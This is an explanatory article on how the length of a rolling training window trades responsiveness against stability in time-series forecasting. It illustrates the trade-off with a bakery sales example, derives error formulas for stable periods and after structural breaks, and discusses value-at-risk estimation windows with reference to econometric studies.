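# Training-Window Length in Time-Series Forecasting: Responsiveness Against Stability

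## What a training window is

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as daily sales or quarterly inflation. Forecasters often predict its next value by fitting a model to only the most recent observations. These observations are the training window, and the number of them, N, is its length. The choice of N matters because old data goes out of date. Forecasts from a 7-day window adjust quickly to a change, but two or three unusual days are enough to distort them. Unusual days mostly cancel out in a 30-day window, but the forecast can lag for a month after a real change. Economists face the same problem over longer periods. In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) ask whether someone forecasting inflation in 2018 should use the last 30 years of data or the last 10.

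### One forecast, step by step

Suppose a bakery forecasts tomorrow's bread sales by the mean of its last N daily counts. (The figures are made up, and sales have no weekly pattern.) For a while it sold about 101 loaves a day. Then a rival shop closed, and over the last 11 days sales have run at about 120. The counts for the latest week are 118, 125, 121, 114, 123, 119 and 127. The rule is

forecast for day t + 1 = (sum of the counts on days t − N + 1 to t) / N

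With N = 7, the counts add up to 847, and the forecast is 121 loaves. The week before adds 777, so N = 14 gives 1,624 / 14 = 116. The 16 days before that add 1,616, so N = 30 gives 3,240 / 30 = 108. The next day the bakery sells 117 loaves.

| N | Days in the window from before the rival closed | Forecast | Error (outcome minus forecast) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 121 | −4 | 16 |
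| 14 | 3 | 116 | +1 | 1 |
| 30 | 19 | 108 | +9 | 81 |

The 14-day window did best here by luck, because three outdated days pulled its forecast down and sales happened to come in below their new level. One day gives very little evidence about which N is best, so the bakery repeats the exercise every day through the year. The next morning, the 7-day window loses the 118 and gains the 117, which moves its forecast to 120.9. The average of all the squared errors is the mean squared forecast error, the usual measure of accuracy in this field. Squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, list several other measures, including the mean absolute error. But Rossi (2021) points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that most of the theory on weighting old and new data assumes squared error.

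The bakery forecasts one day ahead, so its forecast horizon, h, is 1. A longer horizon makes the training data older. If a regression predicts sales 28 days ahead from today's conditions, its newest training example pairs conditions from 28 days ago with today's sales.

The daily variation around 120 is noise, the part of each observation that no past data can predict. Its variance is σ². The jump from 101 to 120 is a break, or abrupt change, which is a sudden and lasting shift. Its size is Δ (here 19 loaves), and the time since it happened is s (here 11 days). A break can also change a relationship without changing the level, for instance if hot weather stopped reducing bread sales. Drift is change that arrives in small steps every period, as when a neighbourhood slowly fills up with new residents. The drift ratio, q, is the variance of the level's change per period divided by σ², so it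 measures how fast the level drifts relative to the noise.

### Rolling, expanding and fixed samples

The bakery uses a rolling scheme, in which the forecaster refits at each step on the latest N observations. Under an expanding scheme, it would also refit every day, but on all the counts so far. Under a fixed-sample scheme, it would compute one mean at the start and use it for every later forecast. If the bakery starts with 30 days of data, then a day later the rolling window covers days 2 to 31, the expanding window covers days 1 to 31, and the fixed sample still covers days 1 to 30.

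The names for these windows vary. Clark and McCracken, like many econometricians, say "recursive" for expanding, and *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) uses "sliding" for rolling. The term "rolling origin" is more confusing because it describes a way of testing forecasts, in which the forecaster moves the starting point forward through the data and forecasts again from each new point. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that a rolling origin can go with either an expanding or a rolling window.

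An expanding window becomes steadier and slower to respond as it grows. After a year, a new count moves the bakery's mean by only 1/365 of the gap between them. An expanding window suits a short series, where every observation matters, or a series that never changes. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, cite the econometrician Kenneth West's view that rolling windows may be preferable when a series has breaks. They also cite a comparison by Faust, Rogers and Wright in which the expanding scheme almost always had a lower mean squared error than the fixed sample. In practice, though, they find that the choice among the schemes "more often is entirely arbitrary".

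How much the choice of window matters also depends on the model. Exponential smoothing averages all past data with weights that shrink by a constant factor per period, so dropping the oldest observations barely changes its forecasts. An ordinary regression gives a training example from three years ago the same weight as one from last week, so a rolling window can make a significant difference. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* also mentions a compromise for short series, which is to start with an expanding window and switch to a rolling one later.

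### Other lengths that are not N

People use the word "window" for several things, and some confusion about training windows comes from nothing deeper than that.

**Input length** is the number of past values a fitted model reads each time it makes a forecast. Take an autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its own recent values, with seven of them:

forecast = c + a₁ × (today's count) + a₂ × (yesterday's count) + … + a₇ × (the count six days ago)

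The forecaster fits the eight coefficients, c and a₁ to a₇, on the last 365 days, so the input length is 7 and N is 365. Each training example consists of seven consecutive counts plus the count that followed them, so 365 days supply 358 examples. Doubling N to 730 gives 723 examples and more precise coefficients, but the model still predicts from one week of counts. If the forecaster doubles the input length instead, the model predicts from two weeks of counts and has seven more coefficients to fit.

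The two lengths also constrain each other. With N = 30, this model has 23 examples, which is few for fitting eight coefficients. With N = 14 it has seven, too few to determine the coefficients, and with N = 7 it has none. A 7-day training window is therefore sensible for the bakery's mean but impossible for fitting this autoregression. The forecasts can still respond quickly when the training window is long, because yesterday's count enters the autoregression directly and only the coefficients change slowly.

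The distinction is less clear for a moving average. One can describe the bakery's 7-day mean as a single number fitted on seven days, or as a fixed formula that applies a weight of 1/7 to each of seven days. Both descriptions are right, but the two lengths are the same only in simple cases like this.

In sktime, an open-source Python library for time series, the argument `window_length` means input length in *make_reduction* and training-window length in *SlidingWindowSplitter*. The default is 10 in both. *make_reduction* turns a forecasting problem into a regression, and its documentation gives an example with 14 training observations and a `window_length` of 9. That leaves five training examples for forecasting one step ahead and two for forecasting four steps ahead directly. *SlidingWindowSplitter* cuts a series into training and test pieces, and `window_length` sets the number of observations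 in each training piece.

**The interval between refits** is how long the forecaster keeps a fitted model before refitting it. If the bakery recomputes its 7-day mean only once a week, N is still 7, but by the end of the week the forecast uses counts that are 7 to 13 days old. This affects a regression less, because it can use new inputs every day while its coefficients stay the same.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, varied only this interval. The study used 28,298 daily series of Walmart product sales and "global" models, each fitted to all the series together. Each model started with at least 730 days of data per product, used an expanding window, and forecast 28 days ahead over a test year. The refit interval ranged from 7 days to 364, which amounts to never refitting. For all but one of the models, the error of the point forecasts hardly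 changed, rising by less than 5% even without refitting. Forecasts of the range of likely sales got worse as the interval grew. Zanotti attributes the good results to stable demand in these data, so they are weak evidence for a series that has just had a break. They also don't carry over easily to models fitted to one series at a time. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), a follow-up, found that the trade-off between accuracy and stability is much milder for global models than for single-series ones.

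**The validation stretch** consists of recent observations that the forecaster sets aside to compare how well candidate windows would have forecast them. The bakery might take the last 60 days and calculate what the 7-day and 30-day means would have predicted for each day the evening before. The validation stretch is then 60 days long, whichever N the forecaster is testing. Its length determines how far the forecaster can trust the comparison. Brooks and colleagues describe a trade-off in any split between fitting and evaluation, because too little data for fitting makes the forecasts imprecise and too little for evaluation makes the measured error unreliable. They cite a finding that it typically takes more than 100 forecasts to show that one model is significantly better than another. Economists with quarterly data rarely have that many. Many studies simply use about two thirds of the sample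 or more for the initial fit.

### Why fitting cannot choose N

Fitting a model means choosing the coefficients that bring it as close as possible to the data in the window. For the bakery, the mean does this because it has the smallest sum of squared distances to the N counts of any single number. Trying every window length and keeping the one with the closest fit is not a reliable way to choose N.

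That would select N = 1 every time, because the mean of a single count is that count and the fit is perfect. More generally, when the level is steady and the noise on different days is unrelated, the average squared distance between the counts and their own mean is σ²(1 − 1/N). This shrinks as N shrinks, while the forecasts get worse. The autoregression has the same problem. With 15 days of data, it has eight examples and eight coefficients, so it will normally reproduce all eight outcomes exactly, even if its next forecast is absurd.

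The window length N determines which observations enter the fit. Fits at two different lengths use different observations, so a closer fit at one length is no evidence of better forecasts. N is therefore a hyperparameter, a setting the forecaster must fix before fitting starts. To choose it well, the forecaster needs either outcomes from outside the window or some assumption about how the series changes.

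Inoue and colleagues compare N to the bandwidth in nonparametric estimation, where a statistician draws a smooth curve through scattered points by averaging each point's neighbours and must choose how wide a neighbourhood to use. A rolling regression is an estimator of this kind, with a weight of one inside the window and zero outside. Forecasting is harder in one respect, because the point of interest is at the end of the data and all its neighbours are on one side.

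### The three parts of forecast error

What N trades off becomes clearer once the expected error is split into parts:

mean squared forecast error = σ² + estimation variance + bias²

Noise contributes σ², the average squared error that would remain even if the bakery knew its true sales level. Estimation variance comes from fitting a model to few, noisy observations. The 7-day mean came out at 121, but another equally typical week might have given 118. Bias is the systematic error, caused here by including data from before a change. The 30-day mean is too low because 19 of its 30 days date from when the rival was open, and lucky noise can't reliably correct that.

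Inoue and colleagues derive the first step of this split for regressions. Given the data at hand, the expected squared error equals the noise variance plus a term for the gap between the estimated and the true coefficients. Nothing else remains, because future noise is unrelated to anything the forecaster already has. Averaged over all the samples that chance might have produced, the squared gap then divides into estimation variance and squared bias. (Under drift the level also moves between the last observation and the day of the forecast, which adds the same amount of error whatever N is.)

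The window length N has no effect on σ². A longer window lowers the estimation variance in a steady series, but it adds bias once it includes data from before a change. A short window with high variance can therefore have the same mean squared forecast error as a long window with high bias. Rossi makes this point about competing models, and it applies equally to window lengths.

Rossi's examples also show that forecasts can get worse while a model's coefficients stay the same, for instance because the noise variance has risen. A forecaster who shortened the window because errors were growing would then make the forecasts worse, since the old data were still good and noisier observations require more averaging. Steady forecasts aren't necessarily accurate either. Rossi gives the example of someone who always forecasts a country's average growth rate, a constant forecast that does well in normal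 times and badly in recessions.

### Lengths by convention

In published work, forecasters often choose N arbitrarily or from past experience, according to Inoue and colleagues. They cite Molodtsova and Papell's study of exchange rates and Stock and Watson's work on inflation. Both used 10-year windows, but N is 120 for the monthly exchange-rate data and only 40 for the quarterly inflation data. Rossi forecasts the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, with a 20-year rolling mean of yearly data, so N is 20.

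Exchange-rate and inflation data probably go out of date at different rates, so a ten-year window is unlikely to suit both. The choice of window can also affect what a study finds. *Out-of-Sample Exchange Rate Predictability with Taylor Rule Fundamentals* (Molodtsova and Papell, 2008) reported short-term predictability for 11 of 12 currencies against the dollar, using models based on how central banks set interest rates. Inoue and colleagues warn that forecasting performance is often quite sensitive to window size, so a count like this may well change with 5 or 15 years of data.

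## Forecast error in stable periods

If the rival shop stays closed and nothing else changes, the bakery's sales will keep varying around the same level. The bias is then zero, and N affects only the estimation variance.

### The 1/N law

Each day's count is the true level plus noise with variance σ², independent from day to day. The mean of N counts is therefore the level plus the mean of N noise terms. The variances of those terms add up to Nσ², and dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², so the mean has a variance of σ²/N. The next day's own noise adds σ²:

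mean squared forecast error = σ² + σ²/N = σ²(1 + 1/N)

Compared with a forecast that uses the true level, the mean squared error is 14.3% higher with a 7-day mean, 7.1% higher with 14 days and 3.3% higher with 30. Doubling the window halves this excess, so each doubling reduces the error by less than the one before. Going from 30 days to a year reduces it by only about 3% of σ².

The estimate of σ² from the bakery's latest week of counts is about 20. The typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, is then 4.78 loaves with a 7-day window and 4.55 with a 30-day one. Knowing the true level would reduce it to 4.47. The shorter window adds about a quarter of a loaf to the typical error, which hardly matters. But its forecast is much less steady, typically moving by 0.9 loaves from one morning to the next, compared with 0.2 for the 30-day window.

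Estimation variance matters more when the forecast is a total. If the bakery orders flour for the next 14 days, much of the daily noise cancels out, but the error in the estimated level repeats every day. The expected squared error for a total over H days is Hσ²(1 + H/N). For 14 days, this is three times the error from noise alone with N = 7 and about one and a half times with N = 30.

It also matters when the level is small compared with the noise, as with stock returns. Suppose monthly returns average 0.5% with a standard deviation of 5%. Always forecasting zero adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected squared error, while forecasting with an N-month mean adds 25/N, so the mean is more accurate on average only when N exceeds 100. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) scores forecasts against zero to avoid the noise in an estimated historical mean.

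If the process generating the data never changes, the best training window is all the data. *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions* (Hännikäinen, 2016) used simulations based on US growth and inflation to compare an expanding window with rolling windows and other ways of favouring recent data. The expanding window did particularly well when the model's parameters stayed constant and when only the noise variance changed.

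### Regressions need more data

A regression has more to estimate than a mean. Suppose the bakery predicts sales from p predictors, such as temperature and price, and that these are normally distributed and independent from one day to the next. With no intercept to estimate,

mean squared forecast error = σ²(1 + p/(N − p − 1))

where N counts training examples. *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008) adapts a result of this kind from Breiman and Freedman's work of 1983, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof. For a given window, the errors in the coefficients depend on the inverse of a matrix that records how much the predictors varied, separately and together. In some short windows, a combination of predictors barely varies, which leaves its effect on sales almost undetermined.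 These windows raise the average, which is why the denominator is N − p − 1 and not N.

With one predictor, the error is σ²(1 + 1/(N − 2)). Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) also derive this result in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. With p predictors and large N, the error is close to σ²(1 + p/N), the approximation given in *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021). This is the 1/N law with p coefficients instead of one mean. The approximation is inaccurate for short windows. With 10 predictors and 14 days, it gives 1.71σ², but the exact error is 4.33σ².

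| N | Error of the mean | Error with 10 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.14σ² | too few data to fit |
| 14 | 1.07σ² | 4.33σ² |
| 20 | 1.05σ² | 2.11σ² |
| 30 | 1.03σ² | 1.53σ² |
| 728 (104 weeks) | 1.00σ² | 1.01σ² |

Adding an intercept further increases forecast error in short windows. With 10 predictors, the error rises to 6.43σ² at N = 14 and 1.61σ² at N = 30.

Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three observations per parameter. This is a bare minimum, since by the formula, estimation roughly doubles the error with two observations per parameter and increases it by about half with three. Keeping the excess down to 10% takes about 11 observations per parameter, or 111 days for the 10-predictor model. Larger models need longer windows, so it makes sense to choose model size and window length together, as *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* does.

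The columns of the table are not directly comparable, because good predictors lower σ². In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) calculates the minimum share of the outcome's variance that p predictors must explain for a regression to be expected to beat the plain mean. For 10 predictors and no unusual observations, that minimum is 80% with 14 observations, 39% with 30 and 1.6% with 728. Few sets of predictors explain 80% of the variance, so the mean is normally the better choice for the bakery at N = 14.

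Real predictors often don't follow a normal distribution. A promotion, for instance, is absent on most days and has a large effect on a few. In Tipton's example with 100 observations and 10 predictors, skewed predictors raise the estimation penalty by about a third. Sudjianto and Burakov find in simulations that the formula understates the error in small samples when the predictors have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). The predictors may also be estimates themselves, such as common factors extracted from many economic series. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) adds a separate error term for this and accounts for it when choosing N.

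The limit at N = 7 applies to least squares, but other methods can overcome it. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, which adds some bias but greatly reduces the variance. Tipton applies the formulas to a study that predicted the personality of 624 people from 1,821 measures of their smartphone use. The formulas show that least squares could not have been expected to beat the mean, while ridge regression could.

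### How much information a window holds

The 1/N law requires each day to bring fresh information. Suppose instead that half of any deviation from the level carries over to the next day, as it might during a spell of good weather. The correlation φ between neighbouring days is then 0.5. In a long window, this multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …, which equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), or 3 in this case. The window is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent days:

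effective sample size ≈ N × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

Thirty correlated days give about as much information as 10 independent ones, and seven give about as much as three. For a forecast two weeks ahead, correlation raises the excess error from 14.3% to 35% with the 7-day mean and from 3.3% to nearly 10% with the 30-day mean. Next-day forecasts are affected less, because part of the recent deviation persists into the next day and the window's mean reflects some of it. An autoregression can use this persistence directly and does better than either mean.

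Forecasters sometimes create this correlation themselves. A bank estimating its 10-day risk may calculate a 10-day return ending on every trading day, so neighbouring returns have nine days in common. In *Why risk is so hard to measure*, Danielsson and Zhou (2015) prove that, in large samples, a risk estimate from overlapping H-day returns has H times the variance of one made by estimating one-day risk and scaling it up. By that rule, 300 overlapping 10-day returns give about as precise an estimate as 30 separate ones. The theory implies that standard errors for 10-day returns are 3.2 times as large as those from scaling, and in simulations with independent daily returns they were 1.3 to 3.8 times as large.

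Outliers cause a different problem. Suppose a street festival lifts sales to 190 loaves for one day, 70 more than usual. The 7-day mean jumps by 10 loaves, stays too high for a week and then drops by 10 on a day when nothing unusual happened. The 30-day mean is too high by only 2.3 loaves, but for a month. *Quantitative methods in finance* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) notes these jumps as a weakness of rolling windows. The short window does worse here in squared error, because the festival adds a total of 7 × 10² = 700 for the 7-day mean and about 163 for the 30-day mean.

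### Weekly cycles

Most daily sales series have a weekly pattern, which the bakery example has left out so far. Suppose the bakery sells 190 loaves on Saturdays and 120 on other days, an average of 130. A 30-day window holds four full weeks plus two days, so its mean is 131.7 when one of the extra days is a Saturday and 129.3 otherwise. This swing of 2.3 loaves comes entirely from the calendar and is almost three times the standard error that noise causes in a 30-day mean. A 28-day window always contains four Saturdays, so its mean has no such swing. The swing in a 10-day window is 7 loaves.

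Even a perfect estimate of average daily sales is a bad forecast for Saturday, because it is 60 loaves too low. The bakery could instead forecast each day of the week from its own past sales, but a 28-day window contains only four Saturdays. The expected squared error is then σ²(1 + 1/4), which is 25% above the minimum of σ². Reducing this excess to 3.3% for every day of the week would require 30 weeks of data. A window whose length is a multiple of seven days can still be far too short, and 28-day windows failed for electricity prices (see the section on averaging).

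### Rare events need longer windows

Now suppose the bakery wants to run out of bread on only one day in 100. It needs to forecast the 99% quantile of sales, the number that sales stay below on 99% of days. Every observation helps estimate a mean, but the estimate of a quantile this high depends on the few largest observations. In 250 days, sales should exceed the quantile only two or three times.

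For normally distributed noise, the variance of a 99% quantile read off the sorted data is about 14σ²/N, compared with σ²/N for the mean. Matching the precision of a 30-day mean therefore takes about 420 days of data. The bakery could instead assume normality and calculate the quantile as the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations. That cuts the variance to about 3.7σ²/N, but the estimate will be too low if large surges are more common than under a normal distribution.

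Banks face this problem with value-at-risk, the loss they expect not to exceed on, say, 99% of days. A common method, historical simulation, takes this figure from the sorted past returns. *Market Risk* gives an example with 200 days of returns on the FTSE 100, an index of British shares. The three worst losses are 6.95%, 4.7% and 4.1%, and the value-at-risk is the third, 4.1%. If the next day brought a loss of 5% and none of those three dropped out of the window, the estimate would rise to 4.7%.

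Danielsson and Zhou measured how imprecise such estimates are by simulating 10 million samples for each window length. With very heavy tails, 99% of the estimates from 300 days of data fell between 61% and 246% of the true value. With 10 years of data, the range was 82% to 128%. With thinner tails, the 300-day range was still 69% to 185%. These are best-case figures because the simulated returns were independent and their distribution never changed.

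Prediction intervals, which give a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, behave similarly. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) studies intervals based on a window of recent data and bounds the error in that probability. The sampling part of the bound varies inversely with the square root of the window's length, so halving it takes four times as much data. It also grows with the dependence between observations.

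Rare events also make forecasts hard to check. *Testing value at risk approaches to capital adequacy*, a Bank of England article, cites Kupiec's argument that judging a value-at-risk model requires many observations. A correct 99% forecast should fail an average of 2.5 times in 250 days, but it will fail five or more times in about 11% of such periods. A forecast that underestimates the frequency of large losses by half would fail five times on average.

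### When calm data mislead

A training window from a calm period gives a low estimate of the noise variance σ² and little evidence about how large σ² will be in a crisis. This does limited harm to forecasts of the mean, but it can make quantile forecasts badly wrong, because the distance from the mean to the 99% quantile is proportional to the noise's standard deviation.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let banks estimate value-at-risk from as little as one year of data, and most banks used fairly short windows. *Procyclicality and Value at Risk* (Youngman, Bank of Canada, June 2009) compares windows of one, three and five years for Canadian shares and corporate bonds. Estimates from the longer windows fell less in quiet times and rose less sharply in the crisis. Many banks lost more than their models had predicted, in many cases several times as much. The UK regulator's Turner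 Review criticised short observation periods, according to the trade-press report *FSA criticises overreliance on quantitative models*. RiskMetrics Group (2009), a vendor of risk models that disputed some of the regulator's reasoning, quotes the review's warning about combining short periods with an assumption of normality.

Short windows can also make a crisis worse. Youngman describes how falling prices raise value-at-risk, which pushes banks over their risk limits and leads them to sell, so prices fall further. A longer window may make short-run forecasts less accurate, but it discourages banks from building up large positions in quiet times.

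Even a long window can contain little market stress. A five-year window ending in mid-2008, for example, began in mid-2003 and covered mostly calm years. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed an additional "stress VaR" calculated from a window that includes a period of stress relevant to the bank's positions. This approach selects data for the events they cover, regardless of their age.

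A long calm period can also occur by chance when the yearly risk of a crisis is substantial. If a kind of crisis has an independent 9.5% chance of starting each year, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, recount how a parliamentary committee asked the Bank of England's chief economist, Huw Pill, why the Bank looked at only the last 30 years when assessing inflation risks. Pill pointed out that monetary policy had worked differently before then, which is a good reason to distrust older data. But the 30 years to 2019 had no shocks as large as Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine. In February 2022, the Bank forecast inflation of 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023, but the actual figure was 10.2%. Other central banks made similar errors. Russia invaded Ukraine later that February, so a longer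 window would probably not have made the forecast accurate, but it could have justified a wider range around it.

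## Forecast error after an abrupt change

When the rival shop closed, the bakery's sales jumped from about 101 loaves a day to about 120, so any forecast that averaged older counts was too low. How long this error lasts depends on N.

### Recovery after a level shift

Suppose the level rose by Δ and s days have passed since. If s is less than N, the window contains s counts from the new level and N − s from the old one. Each old count is too low by Δ on average, so the mean is too low by Δ(N − s)/N, or Δ(1 − s/N). Adding the square of this bias to the error in a stable period gives

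mean squared forecast error = σ²(1 + 1/N) + Δ²(1 − s/N)²

Once s reaches N, the last old count has left the window and only the first term remains. For a shift of three standard deviations of the noise (Δ = 3σ), the errors in units of σ² are:

| Days since the shift (s) | N = 7 | N = 14 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.14 | 10.07 | 10.03 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 6.63 | 8.32 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 3.32 | 6.32 |
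| 14 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 3.59 |
| 30 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

At s = 0, the bakery forecasts the first day at the new level using only data from before the change, so all three windows have about the same error. More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (2021) finds that when a break comes after the last observation and the predictors also need forecasting, the break causes most of the error and the choice of model hardly matters.

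After that, the bias shrinks by Δ/N a day. The squared bias falls fastest at the start and is down to a quarter of Δ² halfway through the recovery. The bakery's shift of 19 loaves is about 4.2σ. Eleven days after the rival closed, the expected squared error is 23 with the 7-day mean, 38 with 14 days and 165 with 30 days, so the 14-day window's win in the first example was luck.

Adding up the squared bias from s = 0 until the window is clear of old counts gives the full cost of the change:

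total extra squared error = Δ²(N + 1)(2N + 1)/(6N)

For Δ = 3σ, this total is about 26σ² with N = 7, 47σ² with N = 14 and 95σ² with N = 30. It is close to Δ²(N/3 + 1/2), so it nearly doubles when N doubles. The total is 69σ² lower with the 7-day window than with the 30-day one. In a stable series, the 7-day window's squared error is 0.11σ² a day higher, so it would take about 630 stable days to cancel that advantage. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how often abrupt changes occur.

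For every window length, the first day contributes Δ² to the total. When forecasts are made h days ahead, each of the first h days contributes Δ², because the forecaster made those forecasts before the change. With the shortest window, N = 1, the change adds no further error after that. This window repeats the last value, which economists call a random-walk forecast, and its error on every later day is 2σ². After a 3σ shift, it beats the 7-day mean from s = 1 to s = 4 and loses from s = 5 onward. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* also finds that random-walk forecasts increase the error when there are no breaks but reduce it once a break has happened.

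A single high count could also be a one-day outlier, like the street festival. The 7-day mean rises by a seventh of the jump either way, which is too little if the jump lasts and too much if it doesn't. An outlier of size Δ adds a total of Δ²/N to an N-day window's squared errors on later days, so the total is only 0.11Δ² higher for the 7-day window than for the 30-day one. After a lasting shift of the same size, the total is 7.6Δ² higher for the 30-day window. Ignoring ordinary noise, the 7-day window has the lower total squared error if at least about one such jump in 70 lasts.

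### Whether to drop the older data

If the bakery knows that its level changed s days ago, it could fit the mean to those s days only. Pesaran and Timmermann show that this isn't always best, because some older data can reduce the variance by more than they add in squared bias. If the bakery also keeps the last m counts from before the change,

mean squared forecast error = σ²(1 + 1/(s + m)) + Δ²(m/(s + m))²

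Let δ = Δ/σ, the size of the shift relative to the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best number of older counts:

m = s/(2sδ² − 1)

This holds if 2sδ² is greater than 1. Otherwise, the error keeps falling as m grows, and the bakery should use all its data.

With s = 7 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives 2.8 older counts, and keeping three lowers the error from 1.143σ² to 1.123σ². For δ = 1, it gives 0.5, and keeping one only lowers the error to 1.141σ². For δ = 3, the bakery should keep none. These gains are small and can never exceed σ²/s, because that is the entire estimation variance of a mean of s counts.

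There is also a simple test of whether m older counts are better than none. They are if

δ² < 1/s + 1/m

The right-hand side, multiplied by σ², is the variance of the difference between the means of the newer and older counts. So older data are worth keeping if the shift is smaller than the standard error with which the bakery could estimate it. A week after a shift, the 30-day window contains 23 counts from before the shift, and it beats the 7-day window only if the shift is below 0.43σ, or 1.9 loaves. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) derive the same one-standard-error threshold for regressions when the forecaster knows the date of the break.

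For regressions, Pesaran and Timmermann find that the best share of older data is higher when the shift is small, when there are few observations since the change, and when the noise was lower before it. The number of observations since the change can matter a great deal. With 10 predictors, a regression fitted to the 14 days since a change has the error of 4.33σ² given earlier. One fitted to 728 days from before the change has an error of 1.01σ² plus the average squared gap between the old and new relationships' predictions, so it is better until the typical gap exceeds 1.8σ. Lower noise before the change matters less. In the example with s = 7 and δ = 0.5, halving the standard deviation of the old noise raises the best number of older counts from three to four.

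The bakery could also keep all the older counts and give them less weight. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011) derives the weights that minimise the mean squared forecast error. With 7 newer counts, 23 older ones and δ = 0.5, the best weights are 33% for the older mean and 67% for the newer one. The error is then 1.096σ², compared with 1.123σ² for the best single window and 1.180σ² for an ordinary 30-day mean.

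All of this requires knowing when the change happened and how large it was. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, estimating both and applying the rule generally did slightly worse than using only the data since the estimated break. Boot and Pick calculate how much larger a break must be to justify dropping older data when the forecaster has to estimate the break's date. In large samples, the threshold rises from one standard error to about 1.2 if the break came 85% of the way through the sample, and to about 3 if it came 15% of the way through. For a 100-day mean, the threshold is a shift of 0.33σ if the break happened 15 days ago and 0.84σ if it happened 85 days ago.

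The older break needs to be larger for two reasons. Soon after a change, a window that starts slightly too early does little harm, because the few older observations it includes also reduce the variance. That benefit is smaller with 85 newer observations, because there is less variance left to reduce. The search for a break also excludes both ends of the sample, so it tends to date an early break too late and discard useful observations from after the break.

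Many real breaks seem to fall below these thresholds. Boot and Pick fitted autoregressions to ten-year windows of 130 monthly US economic series and looked for breaks in the intercept. With one past value as the predictor, a standard test found a break in 22% of the windows, but their own test found one large enough to matter for forecasting in only 10%. With six past values, the figures were 11% and 4%. Adjusting only for the breaks their test found gave a substantially lower average error than adjusting for all those the standard test found.

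### Changes in coefficients or noise

A change in a coefficient may not affect today's forecast. Suppose hot weather used to reduce bread sales and no longer does, while sales on days of average temperature stay the same. A regression fitted to old data will still be right on an average day, but its forecast will be far too low during a heatwave. In Pesaran and Timmermann's formula, the bias depends on the changes in the coefficients multiplied by the current values of the predictors. With several predictors, the effects of these changes can cancel out. The best window for a regression can therefore differ from one day to the next even when the break itself is the same.

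They also give an exact result for the average over all days. It applies to one normally distributed predictor with a mean of zero and no intercept. Let c be the change in the coefficient times the predictor's standard deviation, which is the typical effect of the change on a forecast. Then for s up to N,

mean squared forecast error = σ² + σ²/(N − 2) + c²(N − s)(N − s + 2)/(N(N + 2))

For s = 7 and c = 0.5σ, the error is lowest at N = 12, so the bakery should keep five days from before the change. After a level shift of the same size, it should keep only three, because a mean has a lower estimation variance than the coefficient.

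If only the noise variance changes, older data add no bias. When the noise has increased, Pesaran and Timmermann recommend fitting the coefficients to all the data but estimating σ² from the newer data alone, because including the older, less noisy data would make the estimate too low.

When the noise has decreased, they advise against using older data that were much noisier. For a mean, though, older data can still help if there are enough of them. Suppose the old noise variance was four times the current one and the bakery has seven newer counts. Adding fewer than 14 older counts raises the expected error, but adding more than 14 lowers it because the noise averages out over enough counts.

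### Autoregressions and linked series

The regression results above assume strictly exogenous predictors, meaning predictors unrelated to the noise on any day, past or future. Temperature meets this assumption, but yesterday's sales don't, because they contain yesterday's noise, and neither does a price that the bakery cuts after a bad week. Pesaran and Timmermann acknowledge that the assumption often fails in practice. When it holds, a regression fitted only to newer data is unbiased, so older data can only add bias.

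In an autoregression, data from before the change can reduce bias and variance together, in which case there is no trade-off. The simplest autoregression forecasts tomorrow's value as c + φ × today's value, and in short samples least squares underestimates φ. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, simulate a series with φ = 0.9 and find that the average estimate is only 0.53 from 10 observations and 0.86 from 100. If φ then falls from 0.9 to 0.6, older data push the estimate up and offset some of this error. In their simulations of this fall, keeping three older observations gave the smallest bias in φ even with 100 newer ones. When φ rose from 0.6 to 0.9, older data made the underestimate worse, but keeping 10 to 20 older observations still gave the most accurate forecasts on average.

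They also prove that the forecast errors average zero after a change in the coefficients or the noise variance if the noise is symmetric and the series mean stays the same. Individual forecasts can still be biased. If the estimate of φ is too low, the forecast is too low when the series is above its mean and too high when it is below.

Even a shift in the mean sometimes adds little forecast error. An autoregression with φ = 0.9 forecasts from the latest value, so if it still uses the old mean after a shift of Δ, the added error is only (1 − φ)Δ, a tenth of the shift. This helps explain why the longest windows did best in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations of such a series after its mean moved by one standard deviation of the noise.

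Hännikäinen finds a similar pattern in real data, using an autoregression with one past value. For US inflation after a break in the early 1980s, rolling windows and other methods that favour recent data had forecast errors 7.5% to 52.9% larger than those of an expanding window. The differences were smaller for economic growth after the 2008 financial crisis. These are only two episodes, but they suggest that shortening an autoregression's window as soon as something seems to have changed can increase forecast error.

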